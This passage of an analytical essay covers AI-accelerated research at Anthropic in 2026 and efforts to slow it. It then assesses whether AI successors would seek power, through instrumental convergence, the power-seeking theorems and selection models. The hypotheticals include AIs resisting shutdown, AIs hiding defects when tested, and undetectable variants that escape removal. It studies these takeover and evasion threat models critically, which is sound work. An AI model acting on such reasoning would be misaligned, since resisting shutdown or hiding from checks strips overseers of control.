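AI would be easier to police in one respect, because training the most capable models takes huge data centres full of advanced chips, all of which depend on ASML's printing machines. He worked with a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment. But AI would also be harder to police because far more people have a reason to break the rules. Companies expect to earn enormous sums from each improvement, and governments expect military advantages.

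### AI that helps to build AI

By 2026, AI companies were using their models to develop the next ones. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. Code output is a poor measure of progress, however, because engineers can write more code without improving a model.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI's help doubles the pace of capability improvements. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but said the true figure might exceed two.

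METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's best guess for AI's share as about 80%. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.)

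METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based its announcement to investors on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Its position therefore changed from "not yet" to "met" in about three months, partly on the basis of a forecast.

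Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The doubling also looks less certain because METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

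Some employees had much higher impressions of the speed-up. The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. They may simply have exaggerated, but both figures could be right. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the total speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/12}.$$

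This equals 2 when $f$ is about 55%. Under these assumptions, even an AI that did its 55% instantly would raise the speed-up only to 2.2, because people would still do the other 45% at their old pace. Progress would become much faster only as AI took over the remaining work. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent this. But METR also concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, according to a reply by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

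### Trying to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research, so that slowing down would be an option. The signatories said every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Their complaint is close to Sutton's first step, but they treated the lack of coordination as something governments could fix.

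On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the essay's publication. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

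The American government's response was mostly voluntary. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists its commitments: internal controls, a team to oversee them, an outside assessment and a board committee to receive the results. None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord also provides for regular meetings on safety standards, which may matter because competition law can treat an agreement to slow down as a conspiracy. Someone has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that they agreed to improve their products more slowly. Competition law could therefore make it harder for companies to avoid building a successor.

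The US government can act quickly on AI when it chooses to. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. But the department cited national security, and a country can keep a technology from its rivals while developing it as fast as possible.

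Anthropic took a further step of its own on 30 November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with mandatory testing and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions), in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable, and it wants a law that makes every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days.

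Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, since only the company knew the original date. It adds that in October, when a false statement would have carried legal risk, Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month, so some delay probably happened. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, a year at the doubled pace would still have produced about 1.8 years of progress at the old pace.

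Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal.

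The threat from China may be smaller than Amodei's argument suggests, because Chinese companies rely partly on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American laboratories. They learn from the outputs of American models and copy methods that others have already shown to work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would therefore slow down too, at least for a while. This makes restraint by one country more useful than it would be if each country developed AI independently, but it would only delay a determined follower, which could go on to make its own discoveries.

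A lasting agreement would need some way to detect cheating, as the Soviet weapons programme showed. Anthropic acknowledged this in June, when it suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. According to Scientific American, the company said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly prove that they had slowed down. AI inspectors could count chips and measure data centres' electricity use, much as missile inspectors could count launchers, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a permitted data centre was serving customers or training a successor.

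## Would a successor seek resources and power whatever its goals?

According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals (the things they want for their own sake) have reason to seek the same means. A hospital and a drug cartel, for example, both need money. A successor that takes charge might therefore have reason to gather resources and power whatever it wants, though it might not go on to do so.

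The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, set out an early version of the argument, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave it its best-known form. It needs four premises:

1. The successor has final goals and chooses the actions that it predicts will best achieve them.
2. Some means, such as survival and resources, help to achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations.
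3. The successor is intelligent enough to see this.
4. These means are worth what they cost, and the successor has no goal that rules them out.

Premise 3 is easy to accept for anything that could take over from humanity. Premise 4 often goes unstated, although Omohundro allows for exceptions by defining his "drives" as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro defended premise 1 with the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person would keep driving in circles, wasting time and fuel. A theorem in economics shows that an agent avoids this kind of waste only if it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some measure of success, called its utility function. Omohundro expects that AI systems able to rewrite themselves will remove inconsistencies that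 might leave them worse off.

But consistency doesn't require ambition, since an agent that always prefers to do nothing is consistent. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mentions a more practical reason to expect premise 1 to hold. Developers may deliberately build AIs that people can direct toward a goal, because such systems are useful.

### Four reasons for four means

Omohundro illustrates the drive for *survival* with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. If someone switches it off, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it places no value on its own existence. An agent has this reason only if its goals extend into the future and it can do more for them than whatever would replace it. Bostrom points out that a program that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any particular copy, as long as one with the same goals survives.

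For such a program, keeping its goals may matter more than survival. A chess robot that someone reprograms to play draughts will win fewer chess games. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goals, because once the robot has switched to draughts, it no longer wants to win at chess and so isn't neglecting any goal it has. They may be right about rationality, but their argument is less helpful for predicting behaviour, because the robot decides whether to allow the change while it still wants to win at chess. A gambler who asks a casino to bar him similarly protects a present goal against a later one.

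Bostrom argues that a machine could have reason to seek more *resources* than the electricity it needs to run, even without the desires for status, friends or a mate that often lead people to seek them. Advanced technology could turn almost any matter and energy into something useful, such as computers, backups or defences. Resources would also become easier to acquire. Once an AI could build a spacecraft that copied itself from local materials, it would have to supply the materials for only the first one. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to protect it. An AI would have less reason to seek resources if the technology required too many resources itself, or if rivals already held everything within reach.

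*Power*, in the sense of the ability to overcome opposition, is important when others might refuse to trade with an agent, seize what it has or switch it off. An agent that everyone is happy to help needs resources but not power. Trying to get power can also turn neutral parties into opponents. Writers on AI often use a broader definition. Bales, following the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, uses "power" for roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. By this definition, it is almost trivially true that power is useful for most goals, but whether ruling over others counts as power is still an open question.

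*Innovation* lets an agent get more out of everything it already has, and the gain lasts. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 paperclips a day and could stop for 100 days to develop a method that is 1% better. It would lose 100,000 paperclips and then gain 10 a day, so making up the loss would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The research is therefore worthwhile for an AI that wants paperclips over the next million years, but not for one that has to fill an order within a year. Omohundro applies similar reasoning to an AI's own intelligence, since a lasting improvement there would help with everything it did later.

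Bostrom gives several reasons why an agent might not innovate. Handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have understood that the looms were more efficient, but the looms would have taken away their livelihoods. Intelligence can also become a waste. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

A *singleton* is a single decision-making order with enough control to prevent any serious rival. It would no longer face an arms race that pushed it to innovate, and it might avoid technologies that could help rebels. Bostrom still expects a superintelligent singleton to perfect most technologies that would help it shape the world, such as space travel. The argument that a successor would innovate is therefore weakest for one that has no rivals and has already achieved most of what it wants.

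### The power-seeking theorems

Arguments like these rely on examples, and a critic can always reply with a goal that doesn't fit. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a result that holds for most goals. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that move an agent between states. A goal assigns a reward to each state. An optimal policy is a plan that collects as much reward as possible, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1.

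Let $V^*_R(s)$ be the most that an agent with goal $R$ can expect to collect if it starts in state $s$. Turner and colleagues define the power of that state as an average over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't control where it starts. The fraction in front turns the total reward into an average per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two independent rewards.

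The theorem also needs a symmetry condition. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and swapping some states matches each future on the left with a different one on the right. Swapping the rewards in the same way then turns every goal that makes left better into one that makes right better, so goals that favour the left cannot outnumber those that favour the right.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Dying is best under two of them, and staying alive is best under the other four.

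Turner and colleagues define "most goals" in the theorem by taking any goal and counting all the versions of it that assign the same rewards to different states. At least as many of these versions favour the action that leaves more options open as favour the one that leaves fewer. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with no further options, so agents that care about their average reward over the very long run tend to avoid it.

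### Four rooms

The answer depends heavily on where the goals come from, as a small example shows. An agent must settle permanently in one of four rooms. The left door leads to one room, and the right door leads to a hall from which the agent can choose any of the other three. Each room's value to the agent is drawn independently from the same distribution, say a random number between 0 and 1. Each room is equally likely to be the best, so the right door is the better choice three times in four. With $k$ rooms on the right, the chance is $k/(k+1)$.

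Now suppose that the agent's designers make the left-hand room more attractive by adding a bonus $b$ to its value. If $b$ is between 0 and 1, the chance that this room is the best becomes

$$b+\frac{1-b^4}{4}.$$

With a bonus of 0.25, the chance is almost exactly 50% and the bias towards having more options disappears. With a bonus of 0.5, the left-hand room is best 73% of the time. If that room stands for letting people switch the agent off, most agents with these goals would allow it.

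The theorem still holds here, because the designers could have attached the bonus to any of the four rooms, and three of those four versions would favour the right-hand door. But designers don't attach it at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify good goals, though they add that it may be hard to find goals that avoid harmful power-seeking. The bonus in the example can be modest because no room on the right is worth more than 1. Even with 99 rooms on the right, a bonus of 0.49 would restore even odds. If the rooms' values had no upper limit, the best of a million rooms could be worth far more than any bonus the designers had planned.

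Other changes to the example matter just as much.

| Version of the example | Chance that the right-hand door is better |
|---|---|
| Three rooms on the right, independent values | 75% |
| 99 rooms on the right, independent values | 99% |
| Left-hand room has a bonus of 0.25 | 50% |
| Left-hand room has a bonus of 0.5 | 27% |
| Chance, not the agent, picks the room on the right | 50% |
| The three rooms on the right are always equally valuable | 50% |

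When chance picks the room, the agent has more possible futures on the right but no more control, so the advantage disappears. It also disappears when the rooms on the right are all equally valuable, because the agent gains nothing from choosing between them. Similar outcomes usually have similar values, so counting them separately exaggerates the value of having options. One could just as easily divide shutdown into "switched off on Monday", "switched off on Tuesday" and so on, but these would offset the options on the right only if the agent cared which day it was switched off.

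### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also asked what an agent with random desires would do. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its desires and that give it more choices later. By "biased" he means only that the agent is more likely to make a choice than if it picked at random, so with ten options, an 11% chance would count. He thinks these biases give only weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

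Gallow also compares complete plans, each of which settles in advance what the agent will do in every situation. If an agent's desires are random in his sense, any one plan is as likely to be better than another as to be worse. Gaining resources could still have an advantage as a first step, because many plans can begin with it. In the example of the four rooms, each room on the right has only an even chance of beating the one on the left, yet the right-hand door is better three times in four. Nearly all of an AI's best plans could similarly begin with improving its technology, even if no single plan was likely to be the best.

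Gallow's third bias, towards having more choices later, already allows for this. But the biases can conflict, because plans that leave many choices for later often leave more to chance. Someone who moves to a big city to find work has more options than someone who takes a job in the family shop, but less idea of how things will turn out. It is hard to say which bias would be stronger for a successor without knowing how well it could predict and control events.

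### From optimal plans to trained machines

The original theorem concerns optimal policies, but real AI systems rarely find the best possible plan. Turner and Tadepalli showed that a similar result holds for any *retargetable* decision process, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. This covers many imperfect agents, even one that picks outcomes at random, but not an agent that makes the same choice whatever its settings, such as a Pac-Man that always runs into the ghost. Developers want AI they can direct to many tasks, so useful AI is probably retargetable to some extent.

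Turner and Tadepalli also warn, in a footnote, against assuming that a trained system's goal is the reward it was trained on. Reward changes a network's internal settings, but the network need not end up trying to maximise reward. A student who gets high marks for clear essays may become a clear writer without caring about marks. If the same is true of networks, we can't learn how common different goals will be among trained machines by counting the possible reward functions.

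The option with more power in the theorem's sense also isn't always the better one. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one route keeps all three possible endings open and a more direct route leads to only two. The route with three endings has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the direct route is better for two-thirds of randomly chosen goals, because the best ending is usually one of the two it reaches. Similarly, a law degree may open more careers than an apprenticeship, but it is a detour for someone who wants to be a carpenter.

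The largest gap in the argument is the step from having many options to taking power away from others. A hiker at a crossroads has more options than one in a dead-end valley, but no more control over anyone else. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking, as they define it, would disempower other agents, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading power-seeking theorems face several serious challenges.

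The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives a more favourable assessment in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not predict much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He expects the idea to predict more about agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. This is especially relevant to a successor, which would already hold most of the influence that humans once had.

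### Some power, or all of it?

Even if power is useful to almost every successor, a successor wouldn't necessarily want as much as possible. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc gives the example of a father who needs some resources and power to care for his children but won't always be better off pursuing more. He argues that to show AI would destroy humanity for the sake of power, one would have to show that doing so was the AI's best option overall for a wide range of goals. Svarc was replying to Herman Cappelen and colleagues, who suggested that more capable agents tend to use more resources. He answers that such agents may also have more varied goals, which could include avoiding violent conflict or deferring to people.

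How much power an agent would want depends heavily on how much it values getting more of what it wants. Suppose that an AI can make a million paperclips if it doesn't try to seize power, a billion if it tries and succeeds, and none if it tries and fails. If it wants the highest possible average number of paperclips, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 0.1%. If it is satisfied with a million, it has nothing to gain by trying.

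Bostrom doubts that a modest target is enough to stop an AI from expanding. An AI that wants only 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check that it had made 32, then check again, and never be completely certain. But each check would add less certainty than the last. If the AI was already 99.9% sure, complete certainty could raise its chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points. A takeover with a 1% chance of destroying the paperclips would therefore lower the AI's overall chance of success.

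Bostrom specifies that the endless checking happens only if the AI loses nothing that matters to it by checking. A modest goal is therefore a better safeguard while others can still resist the AI than after it has defeated them. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. By that standard, a thousandth check still promotes the goal of making 32 paperclips, but that doesn't settle whether the check is worth making.

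Impatience is not a reliable safeguard either. An AI that cared much less about the distant future would place little value on resources it might gain in 100 million years. Bostrom points out that it would also care very little about the resources needed to launch a spacecraft at about that time. It could keep expanding as long as each new spacecraft gained enough resources, soon enough after launch, to justify building it.

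An AI can also have goals about how it gets things done. If it wants to cure a disease without stealing or overruling anyone, seizing a laboratory would not achieve its goal. Bales mentions that training could produce such restrictions. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

Omohundro is less optimistic about restrictions. He suggests that an AI with an aversion to changing its own code might build other agents to make the changes. This is a good objection to a narrow rule, which may leave loopholes that the AI has reason to use. But an AI that cared about the rule's purpose would have no reason to look for loopholes. Developers don't yet have a reliable way to ensure that a trained AI cares about a rule's purpose as well as its wording.

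If successors' goals vary, a few with unlimited ambitions might matter more than many with modest ones. Competition could favour the ambitious ones, but that would be a separate source of power-seeking, since instrumental convergence doesn't depend on competition.

### An AI with a control problem of its own

Even an AI that would benefit from unlimited power might not try to get it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models a "jungle" economy in which the strong can take everything from the weak. An AI that wants only paperclips starts with no strength. If it could turn resources directly into strength, and each increase brought in more resources than it used up, it would keep going until it was as strong as the strongest human and could take everything.

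Gans then assumes that an AI can't gain this kind of strength by itself and has to create another AI that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would pursue power instead of paperclips and become stronger than its maker, so it would take all of the paperclip AI's resources. A paperclip AI that foresaw this would not switch the specialist on. It would face the same control problem as the humans deciding whether to switch on the paperclip AI.

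The paperclip AI would still create research AIs to improve its methods, because in the model they cannot seize its resources. The research AIs would refuse to create a power-seeker for the same reason the paperclip AI would. These AIs would therefore innovate but get resources only through voluntary trade, so a successor could pursue innovation without seizing resources or power.

Gans discusses two ways his argument could fail. First, the paperclip AI might be able to give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it gained. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be sure it had enough power to finish the job and might keep accumulating more. Second, the AI might be able to strengthen itself without becoming an agent with different goals. Gans leaves this question open, but it is a serious problem for his argument because software can run on faster chips,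 or in more copies, without any change to its goals.

The model also assumes that the paperclip AI is certain to lose control. Suppose instead that it has 10 units of resources, a loyal specialist would bring this to 1,000, and a disloyal one would leave it with none. An AI that wants as many resources as possible on average should take the risk if the chance of loyalty is above 1%, but an AI that needs only 10 units should still refuse. Gans's argument therefore works better for AIs with modest goals than for the paperclip maximiser he was writing about.

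## Would competition select for successors that seek power?

Competition could fill the world with power-seeking AIs even if most AIs had no reason to seek power. The few that did would only need to leave more copies than the others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gave this argument its best-known form. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and his argument has five steps:

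1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds of system spread more than others.
4. Natural selection therefore acts on AI systems, and it tends to favour selfish behaviour.
5. The most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

We can easily accept that AI systems differ and spread unequally. Step 2 is less obvious, because Sutton expects AIs to design their successors from scratch. Hendrycks replies that selection requires only that successors resemble their predecessors. Even when engineers train an AI from scratch, they reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked before.

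To show how selfishness could spread, Hendrycks imagines a company that tells its AI never to break the law and a competitor that tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The competitor's AI can do everything the law-abiding one can, plus a few things that are profitable but illegal. It will therefore tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks also expects AIs to last longer if they are hard to switch off, and to spread further if they gain money and influence.

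One of his own examples counts against part of this. Some websites required Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, and Microsoft stopped users from removing it, which may have delayed its decline. People still abandoned it for Chrome and other browsers because it had become slow, unstable and insecure.

Hendrycks also worries that AI systems have become harder to understand over time. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but they mostly can't do this with today's systems. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for better performance. It is weaker evidence about selfishness, since a program can be impossible to understand and still do what its users want.

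### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent to spread its own information, often at the expense of others. "Information" means whatever passes to later versions, such as genes or computer code. The agent need not intend to be selfish. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. The fluke presumably has no plan, but its ancestors spread because they had this effect on ants.

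An AI could be selfish in the same way without wanting anything. Hendrycks writes that an AI is often behaving selfishly when it automates a task and leaves a person jobless. By that standard, electronic calculators were selfish when they replaced clerks who did sums by hand, but calculators never sought power.

Cattle spread widely without gaining power, because people found them useful. An AI could similarly leave billions of copies by being pleasant and obedient. Selection would produce power-seeking AIs only if seeking power were a better way to spread than pleasing people.

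### A model of copying and removal

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% without building a formal model, even though such models are common in evolutionary biology and economics. He wanted a model to include people's tendency to copy and recommend the AIs that please them. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants.

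A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that a power-seeking variant makes up 1% of all AI copies. In each round of copying it spreads faster than ordinary AIs by a fraction $s$, and people then find and remove a fraction $r$ of its copies. With $p_t$ as the variant's share after $t$ rounds, the formula for the spread of a gene variant needs only one extra factor, for removal:

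$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\big[(1+s)(1-r)\big]^t\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

The variant grows if $(1+s)(1-r)$ is above 1 and declines if it is below 1. With a 10% advantage ($s = 0.1$), it declines only if more than $0.1/1.1$, or about 9%, of its copies are removed each round.

| How the variant spreads | Copies removed per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | None | Half of all copies after 48 rounds |
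| 10% faster | 5% | Half of all copies after 104 rounds |
| 10% faster | 15% | Falls to 0.035% after 50 rounds |
| 5% slower | None | Falls to 0.08% after 50 rounds |

People can therefore stop the variant's spread without catching every copy, as long as they remove copies faster than its advantage replaces them. The time they have depends on how long a round lasts. 48 rounds take 24 years if each round is a new generation of models every six months, but only about seven weeks if AIs copy themselves daily.

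The outlook is much worse if some copies can escape detection. Suppose that people remove 15% of the variant's detectable copies each round, but one in a thousand of its copies has a form they can't detect. For about 40 rounds the policy appears to work, and the variant's total share falls from 1% to about 0.1%. By then the undetectable form makes up 40% of the variant's remaining copies. It keeps growing by 10% a round, and makes up more than half of all copies after about 121 rounds. Removing more of the detectable copies would not prevent this.

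This assumes that hiding doesn't reduce the variant's advantage. But an AI that behaves well whenever someone might be watching has to give up some of the behavior that made it spread. If hiding reduced its advantage from 10% to 2%, it would need about 580 rounds to make up half the population, and if hiding removed the advantage, it would stay rare.

Most of the dispute over Hendrycks's argument is about the parameter values in this model. His critics doubt that seeking power would help an AI spread, and expect people to catch most exceptions. Those who share his fears think ruthless AIs would have an advantage, some would escape detection, and people would get worse at removing them.

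Developers can also change the copies instead of removing them. Hendrycks bases his claim that selection applies to AI partly on the Price equation, which separates the two effects:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

Here $z$ is a trait, $w$ is the number of copies an individual leaves and $\Delta z$ is the average difference between the copies and the original. The covariance measures selection, and the other term measures changes made in copying. Suppose that half of all AIs resist shutdown and that these leave 10% more copies than the rest. Selection alone would raise their share to 52.4% in one round. If developers also retrained 5% of the new shutdown-resisting copies to stop resisting, the share would instead fall to 49.8%.

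Cowen also suggested using contracts like those employers use with workers they can't watch. A taxi driver who rents a cab for a fixed fee and keeps all the fares has no reason to slack off, as long as he doesn't mind the risk of a bad day. AIs that were indifferent to risk might work well under similar terms. But such a contract works only if people have something the AI wants and can withhold it, as a cab's owner can take back the cab from a driver who doesn't pay the rent.

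### Breeding and running wild

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection can occur among AIs without making them selfish. They use a framework by Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, in which processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately individuals copy themselves and how much their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses, for instance, multiply at different rates but don't mutate, so they are only marginal examples of Darwinian evolution.

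AI differs from typical animals in several ways that bear on this.

| Dimension | Typical animals | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and sex | Mostly deliberate changes by designers |
| Source of inherited traits | One or two parents | Many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

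Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection weakens when companies borrow each other's ideas, because lines of descent become tangled. That doesn't seem right for a trait that gives its owner an advantage. Bacteria also borrow genes from each other, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and this is one reason antibiotic resistance spreads so quickly. A profitable but dangerous AI design could spread in the same way.

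They think the most important difference is who does the selecting, and I agree. In biology, the usual test of *domestication* is whether people control an animal's reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. When a domesticated population regains control of its reproduction, it becomes *feral*.

Breeders can produce the opposite of selfishness. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes from fur farms, letting only the tamest reproduce. By the sixth generation, some of them whimpered for attention and licked people like dogs. The foxes varied in tameness, inherited it and left different numbers of offspring, so they met all three conditions for natural selection.

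Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses the broad meaning, which includes Belyaev's breeding, to show that selection acts on AI. He then predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses who reproduces. This is a good criticism, but a breeder can still want something dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe.

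They also consider whether competition might force companies to breed dangerous AIs that nobody wants. They point out that flying and nuclear power became safer while companies competed, because customers, regulators and courts punished unsafe companies. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed failures in the airline's security, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

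The comparison with aviation is less reassuring when the people who choose the AI are not the ones it endangers. A passenger who picks a careless airline risks her own life, but a company that uses a ruthless AI to negotiate contracts may get the profit while others bear most of the harm. Such customers will do little to make the AI safer, so regulators have to. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors, because it has many more uses and can fail in many more ways.

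Engineers also understand AI systems less well than they understand aircraft. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, though they sometimes got poisonous crops. In the 1960s, American breeders produced the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps but contained dangerous amounts of a natural toxin. The breeders could withdraw it once tests revealed the problem, but an AI with a similar hidden defect might be able to recognise the test and hide the defect.

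An AI that understood how people were selecting it could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would also have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

Their answer rebuts the claim that deception explains the origin of selfishness, but selection can start with rare accidents. In the model above, the undetectable form started as one in 100,000 copies. It didn't need to intend to deceive anyone, just as a bacterium can survive an antibiotic without knowing that it is resisting treatment.

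Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the result could be very dangerous if AIs did go feral and competed over many generations. They add that intelligent AIs might plan their own development instead of being shaped by blind selection. Planning would let an AI design its own successors, but not its competitors' successors. If the AIs that planned to expand outgrew the others, selection would still favour expansion.

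### Selected to be useful

Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) and sees no reason for AI to want power. He notes that living things die unless they keep finding food and repairing themselves. Natural selection gave them drives that help with this, such as hunger, fear and, in many social animals, a desire for dominance. An AI doesn't maintain itself. If its data centre loses electricity, it stops, and the staff have to restore the supply.

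People keep the AI systems that satisfy them and abandon the rest. Heylighen argues that this selection makes AI submissive, or even sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. Training reinforces the effect, because developers reward a model for answers that people like. He thinks nothing in this process would produce a desire for dominance.

He also describes a danger of sycophancy. Chatbots have encouraged people with paranoid or suicidal thoughts, sometimes with fatal results. Hendrycks similarly distinguishes being useful from appearing useful. If people reward answers they believe are true, an AI that knows more than they do may spread by confirming their mistakes. Both accounts imply that selection for pleasing people can harm them without making the AI want power.

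But an AI can be useful without being submissive to everyone. A trader's AI is useful if it makes money at other traders' expense, and a general's AI is useful if it defeats the enemy. Such systems could become very good at gaining resources and power for their owners. They might keep obeying those owners, but selection for obedience to one person does little to protect anyone else. The owners would also have a reason to give the best of these AIs more freedom to act, since waiting for approval could lose a trade or a battle.

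Heylighen also holds that language models absorb human values from their training text, so their intelligence does not come separately from values. But that text also contains plenty of ambition. If a model can learn kindness without evolving it, it could presumably learn to seek power in the same way. The pressure to be useful might then remove the ambition, but only if people notice it and dislike its effects.

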